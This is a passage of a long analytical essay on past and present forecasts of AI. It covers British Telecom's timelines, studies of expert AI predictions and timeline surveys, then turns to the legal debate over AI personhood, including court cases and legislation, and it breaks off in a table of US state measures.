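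School exams count here as tests of ability, so a machine passes if its answers would earn a pass. A degree also needs a university to award it. Researchers at the University of Reading came close to testing this difference when they secretly submitted AI-written answers to undergraduate psychology exams under the names of invented students, who could not graduate whatever their marks. The results were published in 2024. Markers failed to notice 94% of the submissions and, on average, gave them better grades than real students got.

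The 2024 Nobel Prizes raise the same difficulty. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the physics prize for work that made modern neural networks possible. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the chemistry prize for building AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The entry could fail even if an AI does work worthy of a Nobel Prize before 2030, because the committees choose people.

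The nearest miss among BT's legal predictions is the robot Sophia, whose Saudi citizenship was announced at an investment conference in October 2017, well within the period BT forecast. A right must let its holder do something or stop others from doing something, and nobody has shown that Sophia gained any such power. Sophia also relied heavily on scripted conversation, so it hardly fits BT's idea of an electronic life form. Someone who defines citizenship as a bundle of rights could still count the prediction as a hit.

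In Britain's 2024 general election, a businessman stood for parliament as the human representative of a chatbot called AI Steve and won 179 votes. A win would not have fulfilled British Telecom's forecast of an AI member of parliament, because the businessman himself would have held the seat and the forecast window had closed four years earlier.

### The claim of 85% accuracy

BT's main argument for trusting the lists was its own record. Derbyshire wrote in 2002 that around 85% of the short-range predictions from a similar exercise in 1993 had been accurate to the year. He did not say who scored the predictions or how many there were. In its 2005 announcement, BT claimed 80–90% for the first timeline and did not limit this to short-range entries. Pearson wrote in 2010 that an experienced forecaster can get 85–90% "about right" ten years ahead in areas driven by basic technological progress.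 Between 2002 and 2010, the claim changed from short-range forecasts being right to the year to ten-year forecasts being roughly right, but the percentage stayed almost the same. None of the three versions comes with a list of predictions and verdicts that an outsider could check.

Derbyshire reported three of the successes. In 1993 Pearson had predicted number-plate recognition in use in 1996, the first wristwatch television in 1997 and flat, high-resolution televisions a metre across in 1998. The last was a good forecast, since large plasma sets reached shops in the late 1990s. The other two look much weaker because, unless the original wording was narrower than the newspaper's, both events had already happened when Pearson predicted them. British police were trying out number-plate recognition around 1980, and Seiko began selling a television watch in 1982, although its receiver was a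 separate unit.

Outsiders who checked other entries found far fewer successes. In June 2002 Finney judged that only about a third of the entries for 2002 and 2003 were coming true, mostly as demonstrations or small projects. He also thought that none of the first ten medical entries in the 1997 list, all due by 2001, had happened on a wide scale. His figures probably understate the timelines' accuracy, because wide use is a stricter test than first appearance and the 2003 entries still had time to come true.

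Cerillion, a company that sells software to telecoms firms, examined nine entries from the 1995 list in more detail. A supercomputer passed 10 trillion operations a second in 2001, three years earlier than forecast. People in different places were sharing a virtual space by 2003, two years earlier than forecast, if the online world Second Life counts. But broadband ISDN, a planned successor to the telephone network, was forecast to be in widespread use by 1998 and never was. Telephone exchanges also did not take over speech dialling by 2011, because phones and remote servers recognise the speech instead. The last two forecasts were about BT's own industry, where its staff should have had an advantage. However, Cerillion chose the nine entries itself, and it also listed other predictions that it thought had come true, including widespread distance learning.

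Some of Pearson's product forecasts were far too high. Silicon Republic's *Visions of a Stepford society* reports that he expected phones with 100 gigabytes of storage and Blu-ray discs with up to 100 terabytes by the end of 2006. The phones with the most storage that year held about 8 gigabytes, and a two-layer Blu-ray disc held 50 gigabytes, so the disc forecast was too high by a factor of 2,000.

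Even if the 85% accuracy figure were correct, it would be weak evidence for the forecast about AI rights. One reason is that this forecast looks further ahead. If 85% of forecasts hold up over five years, and the risk of error stays the same in each later five-year period, only 0.85³, or about 61%, hold up over fifteen. More importantly, the timelines mix different kinds of forecast. Three years before a new television reaches the shops, engineers usually have a working prototype and a company has a budget for the factory. A forecaster can learn this from trade magazines. In 2005 there was no draft law on AI rights, and no government was planning one.

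### Why the exams came late and the rights did not come

Late hardware explains part of the delay to the predicted abilities. The early success with supercomputers may have made BT too confident. Cochrane told AFCEA that some inventions were arriving ahead of the forecasts, and he took this as a sign that technology was speeding up. BT's calendar at the time predicted that a supercomputer would reach a thousand trillion operations a second within about five years, but this didn't happen until 2008. The 2005 edition predicted a machine a thousand times faster than that by 2015, but it didn't arrive until 2022.

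Pearson wrote in 2010 that processing speed, memory and storage were about where he had expected but AI was falling behind, so faster chips alone were not enough to keep AI on schedule. He also complained that poor software wasted much of the speed.

Pearson was roughly right about the route to the exams, but he expected progress from one to the next to be slower than it was. He told Wakefield that a machine able to answer unfamiliar general questions could sit a GCSE, then A levels a few years later and a degree a few years after that. The middle years of BT's windows are 2010 for the GCSE, 2013 for A levels, 2015 for a degree and 2018 for a master's, slightly slower than a human student's pace. IBM's Watson answered general questions well enough to beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it could not write an essay or work through a maths paper. Language models passed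 school exams about ten years later than BT forecast, and could soon pass many university exams as well, because they had learned from text at every level at once.

Pearson apparently expected AI to gain rights because he thought machines would be conscious by 2020. Elon University quotes him telling The Observer in 2005 that consciousness was "just another sense" that BT was trying to design into a computer. Even if engineers had succeeded, a legislature would still have had to grant those rights. Customers will pay for an AI that translates speech before it works perfectly, but nobody stood to gain in the same way from an AI member of parliament, and most sitting members would presumably have opposed the idea.

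Pearson tended to treat legal change like a new technology that would arrive by itself. In his 2010 essay he argued that many ideas take about thirty years to become real, citing euthanasia as an example. His school class had discussed it in 1976, and he wrote that British law had started to allow assisted suicide in some circumstances in 2009. Prosecutors had published guidance that year on when they would bring charges, but Parliament had not changed the law, and helping someone to die was still a crime.

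The same essay also undermines BT's forecast of AI rights in 2016–2020, published only five years earlier. Pearson described conscious machines as a bright light seen through fog, visible but several decades away. If rights depended on consciousness, he should have moved their date to the 2030s at the earliest.

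## What studies of past AI predictions have found

BT claimed a high success rate for its timelines but never published the scored predictions. Armstrong and Sotala put the whole spreadsheet for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) online, which let another researcher find the mistake behind one of the paper's main results.

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute collected 257 predictions about AI from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when AI would match human intelligence. Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the volunteer scoring of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala used the 95 to examine whether experts predict differently from other people, whether predictors tend to place AI a particular number of years ahead, and whether they expect it just before their own deaths.

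### Turning 95 predictions into dates

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% chance attached, he took that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If the predictor dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

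These rules lose information. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, so his forecast would count as failed from 2018, although the window is still open. AI Impacts, in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, pointed to a similar problem with wording. People who expect AI "in about 100 years" and people who expect it "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but the midpoint rule can put their predictions 50 years apart.

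Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predicted dates for AI varied widely, with gaps of fifty years common. Predictions most often placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 21 of the 62 labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive, and that their forecasts looked just like the failed ones.

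### The misread column

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the expert labels to a column on how each person had reached the prediction. One of its eight options was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction rested only on an expert's intuition. There were 62 predictions in that category, the same as the supposed number of experts.

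The comparison was therefore mostly between predictions with and without stated reasons. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each had predictions in both groups. Goertzel counted as a non-expert and the magazine journalist Brad Darrach as an expert.

Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again, grouping them by the predictor's field. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means human-level AI, and "AGI researchers" here are people who work directly on building it.

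| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Predictions differ between groups of forecasters, although some of the groups are tiny. In AI Impacts' own version of the data, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to make a career of building it, so the AGI researchers may have been optimists before they had any special knowledge. This gap therefore isn't evidence that either group knows more.

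Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post on his own site, defended the broader conclusion that experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive. He argued that experts still contradicted one another, that many of their past predictions had failed, and that psychologists would expect the task to be very hard. The first point is the strongest, because two predictions fifty years apart can't both be nearly right.

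### Do people predict AI just before they die?

In 1993 the MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes looked at colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that most of their dates fell around the time they would turn seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hope among people who wrote about the singularity. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, drew on both observations to propose a law that favourable predictions about technology tend to be dated no later than the "point", the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the predictor is still alive.

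Armstrong and Sotala found 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of these, or 22%, placed the arrival of AI within five years of the predictor's expected death.

AI Impacts used age to test the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. If a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old both expect to live to 80 and both follow the law, they will predict AI in 50 and 20 years respectively. The correlation between age and predicted wait should therefore be strongly negative. It was −0.017, which is practically zero, and AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI.

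Both tests apply to the strict version, in which AI arrives at the very end of the predictor's life. A looser version, in which people expect AI at some point before they die, is easier to satisfy. For example, in 1961 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who was then 33 and died in 2016, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". But a 40-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years also fits the looser version, whatever the motive, so fitting it is hardly evidence of a fear of death.

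### Always twenty years away

After the correction, the cluster at 16 to 25 years was weaker, but every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the work sound important but too far off for the predictor to be proved wrong during their career. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested a more innocent explanation, that someone with no idea when a technology will arrive may feel that less than 10 years is too soon and more than 50 is overconfident. He also noticed that the median forecast had been getting later by about one year per calendar year.

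It can be rational to keep predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away. If it had a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, regardless of what had happened before, the median wait would be 20 years in both 1980 and 2010. Someone who believed this would be right to keep saying "twenty years", but it would mean that three decades of research had taught them nothing about the date.

The comparison with failed predictions has a separate flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an imaginary case. In a simple version, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30, in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000. By 2012, all three of the 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The 10-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions.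 Failed predictions should therefore give shorter times, on average, than the full set. If the times look the same, something must have changed between the older predictions and the newer ones.

AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results entered as if one person had made them, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. With some missing predictions added, the total was 65. In the cleaned data, predictions from before and after 2000 looked much alike, except for six from before 1980, which all gave times shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The chance of six random predictions all falling below the median is 1 in 64.

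Cleaning the data could not correct for who chooses to make public predictions. A researcher who thinks AI is a century away has little reason to write an article about it. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys tended to give dates about a decade later, although the groups were only roughly matched.

### When expert judgement deserves trust

Armstrong and Sotala also drew on psychological research on when experts are reliable. Experts do well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly, find out quickly whether they were right, and can break the problem into parts. They do badly when these conditions are missing and they have only subjective impressions to go on. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive has almost all the features that make experts unreliable, since the event will happen at most once and a forecaster may wait a whole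 career to learn whether the prediction was right.

BT's staff could soon check their product forecasts by seeing whether, for example, a new television had reached the shops, but they had no such feedback to learn from when forecasting AI members of parliament.

Breaking the problem into parts helps only if someone can check them. Readers could check Solomonoff's assumption about the price of computing against actual prices each year, but they had no way to measure progress towards the "spark of creativity" in Yudkowsky's plan.

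Armstrong and Sotala separated "grind", meaning progress through hard work and money, from "insight", meaning progress that needs a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians, for example, seldom try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware forecasts treat AI as almost pure grind.

The paper recommends judging an amateur's argument without knowing who wrote it, or at least asking whether it would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury. That seems a good rule for experts' arguments too, since their expertise helps so little in predicting AI.

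### Was the field always too optimistic?

In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and found that it is an exaggeration to say AI researchers have promised human-level machines every decade and failed every time. He did find over-optimism between 1956 and 1973, but some of the famous examples are weaker than they look. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Other researchers also complained of invented quotations, and the article, by the same Brad Darrach who was counted among the "experts", gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

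Researchers at the time also disagreed. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. The largest group put the date after 2022, which was a better forecast than any Simon or Good published.

The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about selling expert systems. In 1984, near the boom's peak, researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn colleagues against promising too much.

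Muehlhauser also found that most of the public predictions in the collection came from a narrow circle. Of the 65 that AI Impacts kept, 71% came from three sources: the first AI scientists (5), a close group of 1990s futurists who met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat (18), and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012 (23). A search through other social circles might have produced quite different dates, so patterns in this collection are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

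He thought that if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours in the 1960s, mostly by talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thought he would probably have sided with sceptics such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

### What surveys say now

Surveys collect forecasts from researchers who would not publish their own. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, including the most-cited living AI scientists, conducted in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times. Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues reported the 2023 round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

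The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel called LEAP. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) sets out LEAP's definition of AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a much smaller poll that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026.

| When taken | Who answered | What machines must do | Median date for a 50% chance |
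|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 29 of the 100 most-cited AI scientists | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2050 |
| 2016 | 352 conference authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 conference authors | Same | 2059 or 2060, depending on the report |
| October 2023 | 2,778 conference authors | Same | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 conference authors | Same | 2042 |
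| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Beat top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050 |
| October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | Three to five years away (median answer) |

Conference authors no longer push their predicted dates back by a year every year. Between 2016 and 2024, their expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Their most recent date is eight years earlier than Müller and Bostrom's, even though their definition is stricter, requiring machines to do every task and at a lower cost. The two surveys sampled different people, but opinion has probably moved by more than the dates alone suggest.

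It is hard to know how firmly people hold these views. AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation, and in 2024 the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. The two dates ought to be close, since a job is made up of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as an effect of wording, and the survey's organisers say they don't fully understand it.

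Only about 10% of the researchers invited to take the survey in 2024 replied. The organisers think it underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the organisers find researchers to invite. The answers were 21 months old when they were published.

The LEAP date, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, is later partly because LEAP's standard is high. Muehlhauser's own 2016 definition allowed a machine to cost 10,000 times as much as a worker, whereas LEAP allows five times. If the cost of running a given system halved every year, that difference alone would separate the two dates by 11 years.

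The Cybernews poll is too small to be strong evidence, but its results are odd. About 22% of respondents said AGI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years, yet 52% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have said both that AGI is here or near and that it needs a breakthrough. Unless some of them contradicted themselves by saying AGI exists but still needs one, nearly one researcher in five expects that breakthrough within five years.

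### Forecasting platforms and short-range tests

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has a question on when the "first general AI system" will arrive. To qualify, a machine must pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, among other things. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), a business-news article that gets at least one other survey date wrong, puts the median forecast in 2020 at about fifty years away. The median was about 2031 by the end of 2024, 2033 by early 2026, and October 2032 in July 2026. Forecasters can revise their answers at any time, so the movement in both directions at least suggests that they respond to news.

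Short-range forecasts give experts feedback they usually lack. LEAP asks about the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a given success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the best horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests.

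The experts' answer implies that the horizon will double about every seven months. That was METR's average since 2019, but the horizon had been growing faster since 2024. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed, and the institute has since concluded that benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, while the experts expected this in 2030.

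In one LEAP question, panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that "rapid" progress best described the state of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. Those are different quantities, because a panellist could predict 23% while being sure that most of the panel would not choose "rapid". According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed the wording after criticism.

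Some forecasters still don't define what they are predicting. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the report scores its own predictions every year, and fairly strictly, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the previous ten. But it doesn't define AGI, so this prediction is too vague to judge. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published a month later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also chose 2027, but they defined the event as the arrival of AIs so good at research that a company would rather keep them than the best human team.

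### Which way the errors run

Until about 2020, forecasters who predicted when machines would do particular things mostly gave dates that were too early. Simon and Good did this, as did Moravec on robots and BT on school exams. The more cautious researchers of 1972, whom few people quote, are the main exception.

Since then, forecasts of specific tasks have more often given dates that were too late. In October 2023, AI researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI could build a payment-processing website or fine-tune a language model. Coding agents could probably do both by 2026. Between 2022 and 2024, survey respondents' dates for human-level AI moved 17 or 18 years earlier, probably because progress had surprised them.

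Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks have not necessarily underestimated how soon human-level AI will arrive. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions and a score that companies compete to raise, while a definition of human-level AI such as "every task, better and more cheaply" includes all the work that nobody has turned into a test. Bold predictions about general AI still turn out to be too early. Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026.

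## Legal personhood for AI as a forecast and in the law

Surveys of AI researchers mostly cover what machines will be able to do. Predicting when machines will have legal rights takes a further argument, and the people who published dates seldom gave one. British Telecom printed 2016–2020 without reasons, and Kurzweil predicted only that people would increasingly discuss the subject by 2029. Forecasts of this kind seem to rest on something like the following:

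1. Machines will come to act as persons do.
2. People who deal with such machines will come to see them as persons.
3. Legislatures and courts will then give them rights.

This reasoning would put personhood late in a timetable, because lawmakers have to wait for public opinion, which has to wait for the engineers.

### From behaviour to recognition

The philosopher Hilary Putnam defended recognising robots on the basis of their behaviour in *Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?* (1964). He thought robots might one day insist that they were alive and conscious, and that people would judge the matter more fairly before anyone had a political stake in it. He imagined a robot that is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the same psychological theory describes both. If that theory includes a state that results from damage and leads a person to complain and to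 avoid the source of the damage, the robot has a state with the same causes and effects, in circuits instead of nerve cells.

Two people could know everything about how this robot works and still disagree about whether it feels pain. Putnam concluded that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". He would have decided in the robot's favour, because he thought discriminating between beings by whether their parts are hard or soft was as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

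Paul Ziff, another philosopher, had objected in 1959 that a robot acts tired only because someone programmed it to, and that the programmer could as easily have made it act lively after the same work. Putnam answered that surgeons might one day reprogram people too, and that this would not show that people have no feelings. Ziff's objection is stronger against today's language models than against Putnam's robot. Developers train the models on text in which people describe their feelings, then train them further in how to talk about themselves. A model's statement that it is sad, or that it is not, may reflect only that training.

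In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the legal scholar Lawrence Solum examined hypothetical legal cases, including one in which an AI claims constitutional rights. An opponent might say that the AI lacks something every person has, such as a soul, consciousness or free will. Solum answered that people would have very good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved in the right way and cognitive scientists confirmed that the processes behind its behaviour were relatively similar to those of a human mind. An opponent might also say that people own what they make, but by that reasoning parents would own their children.

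So Putnam and Solum both wanted more than convincing behaviour. Language models already converse much as people do, but nobody has shown that they work as human minds do. In April 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that structures inside a model resemble emotions and help cause its behaviour. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes the researchers' caution that this does not show whether a language model feels anything.

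### What experts expect people to believe

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people when computers would have experiences and how the public would react (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

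The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, including both AI and simulated brains. Respondents could count only systems whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

| Digital minds created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |
| Ever | 73% |

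The probability rises by 20 percentage points in the 2030s but by only 15 in the second half of the century. Respondents seem to have thought that digital minds would come fairly soon or quite possibly never, although their median estimate of the chance that such minds are possible in principle was 90%. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They also cite a larger survey in which the median date for AI with subjective experience was 2050 among both AI researchers and the American public, so the bias may not have moved the dates much.

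For the questions about society, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Most expected a sizeable number of digital minds to claim, consistently and without prompting, that they have experiences or deserve legal protection or further rights. Respondents thought a substantial part of the public would believe in digital minds within ten years of the first one, but that society would be divided. They expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm and limited support for full civil rights. They disagreed about whether the subject would become a major political issue.

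These people were more inclined than most to take digital minds seriously. Yet they expected that even machines that have feelings, and convince many people of it, would probably still lack broad support for their civil rights a decade later.

### Whether the law follows belief

Animals are the closest test of whether recognizing that a being can suffer leads to legal rights. Most people believe that elephants and chimpanzees can suffer, and lawyers have repeatedly asked American courts to treat animals as persons. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) lists the cases, from whales and dolphins in 2004 to the elephants of a Colorado zoo in 2025, and the courts rejected every one. Legislators have instead protected animals through laws against cruelty, which American states began passing as early as 1821, while animals remained property. A legislature that came to believe AI systems could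 suffer could likewise protect them without making them persons.

Under American slavery, having a human mind was not enough for full legal personhood either. Enslaved people had every ability that Putnam or Solum could have required, but the law treated them as property while still holding them to duties. In 1859 Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that an enslaved woman named Amy was a "person" under a federal law against stealing mail, so the courts could punish her.

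Lawmakers have also granted legal personhood to things that few people think have minds. Companies, ships and city governments are legal persons in the United States. New Zealand has recognised the Whanganui River as one, partly because of its spiritual significance to the Māori.

People who think that AI systems will one day be conscious don't necessarily want to give them rights. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on all research that could produce sentient AI. He thinks it would be an atrocity to deny rights to billions of suffering machines, but granting those rights would also be dangerous. One danger Liebman mentions is that a programmer could skew elections by creating billions of voters with a few keystrokes. Caviola and Saad's respondents leaned only slightly towards thinking that a moratorium until 2040 would be good.

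### Personhood as a legal device

Lawyers have long had a definition of a person that does not require a mind. The American jurist John Chipman Gray defined a person in 1909 as a subject of legal rights and duties, and he thought that having either was enough. Liebman calls this the orthodox theory and explains that it fits poorly with whom the law counts as a person. Infants are legal persons, but they would have no rights if rights exist to protect people's choices. If rights exist to protect interests, animals have some under the cruelty laws, even though they are not legal persons.

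The legal theorist Visa Kurki avoids this problem by treating personhood as a bundle of separate protections, powers and liabilities, with no single item necessary or sufficient. The date when an AI becomes a person therefore depends on the theory used. An AI would become a person under Gray's definition on the day a legislature imposed one duty on it, while under Kurki's it might acquire the items gradually over decades, and there might be no particular year in which it became a person.

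The main practical argument for AI personhood, made by some scholars, is that an AI system should itself be liable when it does harm that its makers neither intended nor could have foreseen. But a liable system can compensate its victims only if it has money. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, a court sets the damages at €2 million, and the robot has €50,000 in its own name. If the owner isn't liable, the pedestrian gets 2.5% of the award. Compulsory insurance would pay the whole sum without making the robot a person, as it does for cars. Personhood could even make things worse, because a company could put its riskiest work in the name of a machine that has no money.

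Solum's other case was a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. A human trustee might at first consult an AI, then routinely follow its advice, and finally do nothing but sign documents. Solum considered whether the law should let the AI hold the post alone. He discussed the objections that an AI could not compensate anyone for its mistakes and could not handle events the trust's creator had not foreseen. Insurance might cover the mistakes, and today's models handle unforeseen events far better than the programs of 1992 did. But there is little need for an AI trustee, since companies can already be trustees and use whatever software they like.

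Contracts don't require AI personhood either. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs.

A law on AI persons would also have to specify what the person is. A company has a single entry in a register, but a language model can run as thousands of copies at once, and its developer can retrain it or switch it off. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a contract signed by one copy also binds the other copies or later versions.

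### Bayern's company without members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that American business law already allows something close to AI personhood, without any new statute. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC is a legal person, and its owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern (2016) set out these steps:

1. Someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
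2. The member adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a particular algorithm determines.
3. The member withdraws, so the company has no members left.
4. The company continues to exist, and nobody has the authority to overrule the algorithm.

If the algorithm trades shares, for example, it makes every decision, but the company owns the shares and uses the profits to rent the servers.

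The uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws makes 90 days without a member a ground for dissolution. Bayern's argument works only if an operating agreement can override this rule. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who examined the uniform act and New York's statute in 2018, concluded that the plan would not work.

Bayern also described a version that avoids the problem. The founder sets up two LLCs, A and B, each under the algorithm's control, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, so the rule about empty companies never applies. Corporate law often blocks such arrangements by limiting the votes that go with shares, but LLC laws are more flexible. Scherer agreed that there was a loophole that could let an AI effectively control an LLC and have "the functional equivalent of legal personhood".

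Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, accepted in 2017 that such companies were possible and was alarmed by them. He thought criminals would find them useful, and that states competing for incorporation business would be slow to close the loophole. In practice, though, US rules against money laundering generally require a bank to identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it, and whoever runs the servers can turn them off. No court is known to have ruled on such a company, so it is uncertain whether one would survive a challenge.

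Even if Bayern is right, the legal person is the company, not the algorithm. A founder could write an operating agreement that settles every decision by rolling dice, and the company would still own property and make contracts, but the dice would have no rights.

### Robot rights in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the courts

In December 2006, the British government published nearly 250 short papers, compiled by outside futures researchers, on how the world might change over the next fifty years. One paper suggested that if AI became widespread, there might be calls to extend human rights to robots. With full rights, robots might be entitled to housing, income support and "robo-healthcare", and might have to pay tax and do military service. The paper had no legal effect. Its forecast was very safe, because it would come true if anyone called for robot rights, and Putnam had argued for treating robots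 as conscious 42 years earlier.

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 for a resolution on robots and civil law. It asked the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, to consider ways of dealing with damage that robots cause, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". The resolution was not binding and gave robots no rights. British Telecom had correctly forecast that the subject would reach a parliament between 2016 and 2020.

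The proposal met strong opposition. In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, warned that manufacturers would take less care if robots bore the liability. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission against electronic personhood. They argued that a robot with the legal status of a human being would be entitled to human rights, and that the legal status of a company makes sense only when there are human beings to direct the company. They also thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do.

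The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and in October 2020 the Parliament adopted a resolution stating that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU has since extended its rules on defective products to software, so an injured person can claim against the manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law.

In 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that the robot Sophia was a citizen, but the announcement had even less legal content than the European Parliament's resolution. Liebman notes that the Saudi government has never released a document to support the announcement and thinks it was probably a publicity stunt. It caused outrage because Saudi women needed a male guardian's permission to exercise many of their civil rights. That year, Tokyo gave residency to a chatbot named Shibuya Mirai, also largely for publicity.

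The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has brought a series of test cases. He applied for patents in many countries, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. South Africa granted one in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an application deserves a patent. An Australian judge ruled the same year that an AI could be an inventor, but a higher court overturned the ruling in 2022. A US appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 both held that an inventor must be a human being. Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture with his machine as the author. In 2025 another US appeals court ruled that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because the length of protection usually depends on when the author dies.

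These judges were deciding what "inventor" and "author" mean in particular statutes and didn't have to settle whether an AI could ever be a person. Thaler wanted the patents and the copyright for himself, as the machine's owner, so DABUS would have owned nothing even if he had won everywhere.

### American laws against AI personhood

Legislators in at least nine US states have introduced or passed measures against AI personhood.

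| State | Status | What the measure does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | Bars personhood for AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Gives a general definition of "person" for reading state laws |
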